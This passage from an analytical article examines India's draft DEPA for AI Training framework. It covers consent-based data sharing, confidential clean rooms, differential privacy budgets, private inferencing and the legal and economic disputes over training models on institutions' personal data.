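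Critics also worry that repeated requests will wear people down until they approve everything. Usage figures show no sign of this yet. By the end of October 2026, the network had handled about 620 million consents, around three for each of the roughly 200 million people it had reached. The risk would grow if, as Nilekani wants, "every use case" ran through the system. Long-lasting permissions mean fewer requests, but people may forget they gave permission.

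Sahamati's best reply is that borrowers would otherwise hand over passwords or let apps read their text messages and emails. This is a good reason to prefer account aggregators to the older methods, but it does not make refusing any easier. Since 2022 the Reserve Bank's digital lending rules have barred some of the worst practices, such as lenders' apps reading borrowers' contact lists and call logs. In September 2026 Malhotra told financial technology companies to treat data as a fiduciary responsibility, according to Business Today's *Treat data as a fiduciary responsibility, not as a business asset* (2026). Nilekani was describing what borrowers could do with their own records when he talked of monetising data, though the phrase sounds like the opposite of Malhotra's message. He called the system "a very inclusive idea", but the press reports of his speech do not record any answer to the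 problem of pressure.

India's National Health Authority runs a separate consent-based network for medical records, the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission. Taking part is officially voluntary, but a sick person at a hospital desk may find it as hard to refuse as a borrower does. The risks are also greater with medical records, because a diagnosis can't be replaced like a leaked password and may reveal something about the patient's relatives. Earlier versions of the data protection bill set stricter conditions for sensitive data, including health data. The DPDP Act dropped that category, so it gives psychiatric records the same basic protection as shopping histories.

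## 2023 to 2026: from individual consent to training AI on institutions' data

Nilekani has talked about AI often since 2023, though seldom about consent. In an essay that year, he and Tanuj Bhojwani argued that India's experience with public digital systems could help it spread the use of AI. In 2024 he said India should gather its own data and train small models on it, and leave the largest models to the American companies already spending billions on them. That year, a G20 task force he co-chaired recommended public digital infrastructure to other countries. He and his wife Rohini have also funded AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that collects speech and text in Indian languages. His view had changed little by August 2026, when he told a policy conference in Delhi that value in AI would shift from chips and large models to applications, according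 to IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026).

Consent is fairly simple for language data, because someone who records sentences for a speech dataset knows what the recording is for and can say no. It is harder for hospital scans and loan histories, which institutions collected for other purposes, often years ago. iSPIRT has worked on that problem since 2023, and in October 2026 the IT ministry published DEPA for AI Training, a draft framework based on iSPIRT's work.

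Nilekani does not appear to have commented publicly on the proposal. Reports of the launch quote or list several speakers, including his fellow Infosys co-founder Kris Gopalakrishnan, but not him. The proposal is therefore iSPIRT's and the ministry's, although it extends a system he campaigned for.

### From iSPIRT's proposal to the draft handbook

The 2023 version, described in iSPIRT's *Introducing DEPA for Training*, combined digital contracts, confidential clean rooms and differential privacy. iSPIRT wanted to let several banks train a fraud detector together, or several hospitals train a diagnostic model, without showing one another their records. The ministry launched its handbook at a roundtable in Bengaluru on 31 October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). Business Standard's *India proposes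 framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) dates the launch a day earlier and reports that the draft adds a platform where institutions can exchange data.

The drafters call the problem a "Data Deadlock". Hospitals, banks and public agencies hold data that developers need, but sharing it exposes them to privacy and business risks, they have no trusted way to do it, and the benefits often do not cover the costs. In iSPIRT's *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy*, the volunteer Raj Shekhar argues that a few large companies dominate AI partly because only they can afford to negotiate for such data and prove that they handle it safely.

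Nilekani made a similar complaint about monopoly in 2017, but his remedy then was a law requiring institutions to give people their data. The new framework is meant to let institutions keep control of it. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top official, listed "institutional control" among the things it safeguards, according to webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). This should make banks and hospitals more willing to join than they were to release records to competitors. The bank chooses whether to take part, and none of the steps iSPIRT describes requires anyone to ask the customer.

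### A training run, from listing to audit

Suppose the shopkeeper got her loan and repaid it. Her bank now has repayment histories for her and several hundred thousand other borrowers. A start-up wants to use data from three banks to train a model that predicts which small firms will repay.

Each bank strips out names and account numbers and lists a description of its dataset on the exchange platform. The start-up and the banks then sign an electronic contract that software can enforce. The contract covers which data the start-up may use, for what purpose, with what privacy safeguards and on what financial terms.

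The banks encrypt their records and upload them to a confidential clean room. The clean room relies on a feature of recent processors that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, so even the cloud company that owns the machine cannot see them. The processor also produces a cryptographic proof of which code is running, and the clean room decrypts the records only if the security checks and contract conditions are met. Researchers have found ways around such protections in several generations of processors, so breaking into the room is very hard but not impossible.

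Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, said at the launch that "the model travels to the data". This is a little misleading, because the data can travel too. In iSPIRT's own example, three drug companies upload trial data to a clean room, encrypted so that the other companies cannot read it.

Once training ends, only the model and its logs leave the room, and only the start-up can decrypt the model. A ledger stores the dataset descriptions, contract signatures, hardware proofs and a tally of the privacy budget (explained below). An auditor can use it to check that the banks agreed and that the approved code ran. iSPIRT acknowledges that the ledger cannot be used to establish whether a model is fair or safe, and that companies outside the system can ignore its rules.

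iSPIRT has built working demonstrations for credit risk, brain tumour scans and COVID-19 data. In its update on the software, fine-tuning of large language models was still to come, so for now this is a way to train fairly small, specialised models. Abrar (2026), in *India's DEPA Framework*, reports that pilots are planned in finance and health care.

The drafters write that the framework has "the potential to unlock $500 billion" for India's GDP by 2030. This projection equals more than a tenth of the country's current annual output, and the system's pilots had not begun when it was made. The drafters also repeat the 2020 discussion paper's estimate of unmet demand for credit, a figure that is at least six years old.

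### What differential privacy guarantees

A clean room stops the start-up from reading the banks' records, but the finished model can still leak them. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and attackers have extracted names, phone numbers and medical discussions from them. Differential privacy limits this leakage. A training procedure M satisfies it, with privacy budget ε, if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

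for every set S of possible results and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record. Say D includes the shopkeeper and D′ does not. If ε is small, training is almost as likely to produce any given model with her record as without it, so the model reveals little about her. (A common, slightly weaker version adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side.) In practice, the software usually caps how far one record can push the model at each step, and then adds random noise.

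An observer who starts out 50% sure that the shopkeeper's record was used puts the odds at 1 to 1. With a budget of 1, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.72. The observer can therefore become at most 73% sure (2.72 / 3.72). An observer who starts out 10% sure can reach at most 23%.

Budgets add up across training runs. If the start-up trains twice with a budget of 0.5 each time, the observer's confidence can rise from 50% to 62% after the first run and to 73% after the second. That uses up the budget of 1, and the banks should allow no more training on those records.

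With a budget of 8, the same observer could in principle become 99.97% sure. iSPIRT's introduction to differential privacy explains how a budget works but does not recommend one, and it notes that other techniques may suit some cases better. Until the ministry or a regulator limits the budget, "differential privacy" could mean strong protection or almost none.

The software also has to count each person only once. If the shopkeeper has accounts at two of the three banks and the software treats her as two borrowers, her real budget is 2 and the observer can reach 88%. The mistake would be easy to miss because the banks have removed the names that would link her two records.

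The guarantee also doesn't cover what a model learns about groups. A model may learn that shops in her district often default, and a lender may turn her down for that reason whether or not her own record was in the data. The noise also makes models less accurate. Accuracy tends to suffer most for small groups, because noise that hides one person also blurs a pattern found in only a few hundred.

### Private inferencing

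Inference means applying a finished model to a particular case, such as a loan application. With account aggregators, the lender receives a copy of the shopkeeper's bank statement. iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* proposes running the lender's model on her statement inside a clean room and letting out only the result. This would help enforce the purpose she agreed to, which a consent artefact can only record.

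In the first deployment, a financial technology company asks a simpler question, whether one of its customers already has an account at a large bank. The company encrypts the customer's phone number and tax number and sends them to a clean room that holds the bank's customer list. Samyog, a non-profit self-regulator set up for this purpose, runs the service that manages the decryption keys and releases them only to code Samyog has approved. The company gets back a yes or a no.

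iSPIRT reports more than 2 million of these checks in the first two weeks, 99% of them answered in under a tenth of a second. This suggests that clean rooms are fast and reliable enough for a bank's daily business. But each check looked up a customer in a list, which does not need AI, and the deployment did not train a model, so it is weak evidence for DEPA for AI Training.

iSPIRT also expects the system to spare banks much of the work of managing consent under the DPDP Act. That may be optimistic, because a bank can still be a data fiduciary under the Act without being able to read the data.

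### The dispute over consent

The handbook soon drew criticism, and iSPIRT replied in a post that did not name the critics. According to the post, they argued that the handbook overlooks data principals and benefits only institutions and the companies that build models. They also pointed out that secure access to sensitive records is not new, citing Finland's Findata, the secure data environments of Britain's National Health Service, and a brain tumour project led by Penn Medicine in the United States.

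iSPIRT replied that UPI did not invent QR codes either, and that the value lies in a common standard. The Penn project needed 71 institutions to spend years negotiating separate agreements, which standard contracts could shorten. This is a good answer on novelty, but the comparison with Findata raises another problem. Findata is a public authority that decides who may use Finnish health records and for what. Under DEPA, institutions agree on the use among themselves, and a self-regulator carries out what iSPIRT calls "lightweight audits". A patient who is not asked for consent also has no public body to refuse on her behalf.

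iSPIRT's main argument about consent is that it is "permission, not protection". Millions of people accepted terms that allowed companies to train AI on their data, and the models still memorised some of it. This is a strong reason to add technical protection, but not to stop asking for permission. A patient may object to helping an insurer build a pricing model even if nobody could trace her record, and differential privacy does not address that objection.

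iSPIRT also argues that consent to training cannot really be withdrawn. A bank can stop sending statements, but a record's influence spreads through the whole model, and removing it reliably means training again from scratch, at a cost of millions of dollars. The DPDP rules have already raised this problem for companies. Kawale and Aryan (2025), in *Training AI models using data may need a rethink*, reported that firms would have to remove training data for which they lacked consent. Industry experts told them that deleting the stored data behind a finished model would not make the model less effective, which also means the model keeps what it learned.

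The argument that retraining costs too much is weaker for the models DEPA can train now. Retraining a credit model on tables of loan records may take minutes or hours, so a bank could collect withdrawals of consent and retrain every few months. However, each new run would use more of the privacy budget, so the bank would have to balance honoring withdrawals against preserving that budget.

iSPIRT cites a Canadian stroke registry that needed each patient's consent to include their records. By iSPIRT's account, in-hospital mortality was 6.9% among patients who consented and 21.7% among the rest, so a registry built only from the first group would greatly understate how deadly strokes are. iSPIRT fears that a similar rule in India would leave poor patients at rural clinics out of the data used to build models for cancer or tuberculosis.

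The example shows that opt-in consent can ruin a dataset. But patients who die within days of a stroke, or who cannot speak, are very hard to ask, so much of the gap may come from people who never had the chance to answer. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how many would have refused. The shopkeeper's bank can send her a message at any time, so this problem hardly arises with her.

There are also options between asking everyone for consent and asking no one. A hospital could tell patients about the research and let them opt out, or an ethics committee could waive consent for a particular study. iSPIRT accepts that consent should remain wherever the law requires it, so how often people would still be asked depends largely on the law.

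### The legal basis for training

The DPDP Act gives companies two main grounds for using personal data, which a handbook for Indian AI developers, described on Mondaq, lists as consent and "legitimate use". Singh (2026), in *The consent that was not*, counts employment, state welfare, legal obligations, medical emergencies and information that people volunteer among the legitimate uses, and worries that together they could leave the consent requirement with little effect. None of them clearly covers a bank that helps a start-up train a credit model, though a government agency might have a better case if the model served a welfare scheme.

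The Act also exempts research and statistical work that meets government standards, provided nobody uses the data to make a decision about a specific person. This could cover much medical research. It is less clear whether the exemption covers training a credit model, because the model learns from past borrowers and then helps decide on new applications, possibly from the same people.

Another argument is that the records are no longer personal data because the banks have removed the names. This would be awkward to argue in court, since the handbook's drafters write that "simple anonymization won't work", partly because others may be able to re-identify people.

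iSPIRT argues that clean rooms remove the need for consent to data sharing, since no third party receives the raw data. Even if regulators accept this, training is itself a use of the data, and the shopkeeper's consent covered her loan application. iSPIRT's drug trial example has the same difficulty. The patients agreed only to let one company use their data, and many of them can no longer be contacted. Unless the research exemption applies, a clean room does not obviously solve that.

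### Payment and data collaboratives

In its reply to the critics, iSPIRT puts the marginal value of one person's data "near zero" and calls selling it individually "virtually impossible". This is compatible with Nilekani's case for treating data as an asset, which he repeated in Mumbai two weeks before the launch, because the two claims concern different uses. The shopkeeper's bank statement is worth a lot to a lender deciding on her loan, but almost nothing to someone training a model on a million borrowers' records. If a company paid 100 million rupees for those records, each borrower would get 100 rupees, a little over a dollar, before costs.

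Differential privacy protects a borrower by ensuring that the model would come out nearly the same without her record, which means her record adds very little to it. This makes it hard to give her both strong privacy and a good price for her data. Anyone who wants borrowers to share in the value of a model therefore has to bargain for them as a group.

iSPIRT proposes data collaboratives for this, and says they would give people the bargaining power to negotiate with AI companies. Its more detailed description of them is rather different. There, a collaborative is an intermediary, usually run for profit, that prepares datasets, arranges contracts, collects payments from model builders and passes them on to data providers. In the drug trial example those providers are the three companies, and no patient takes part in the bargaining. A collaborative that earns money from each deal would also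 have a reason to agree to deals that its members might refuse.

Patients and borrowers could still benefit if the members of a collaborative elected its managers, or if its contracts reserved a share of the revenue for them. iSPIRT says DEPA "can build" royalties, shared ownership of models and priority treatment at hospitals that contribute data, and Abrar lists incentive models as part of the roadmap. As of early December 2026, no working mechanism appears to pay people when an institution uses their records to train a model.
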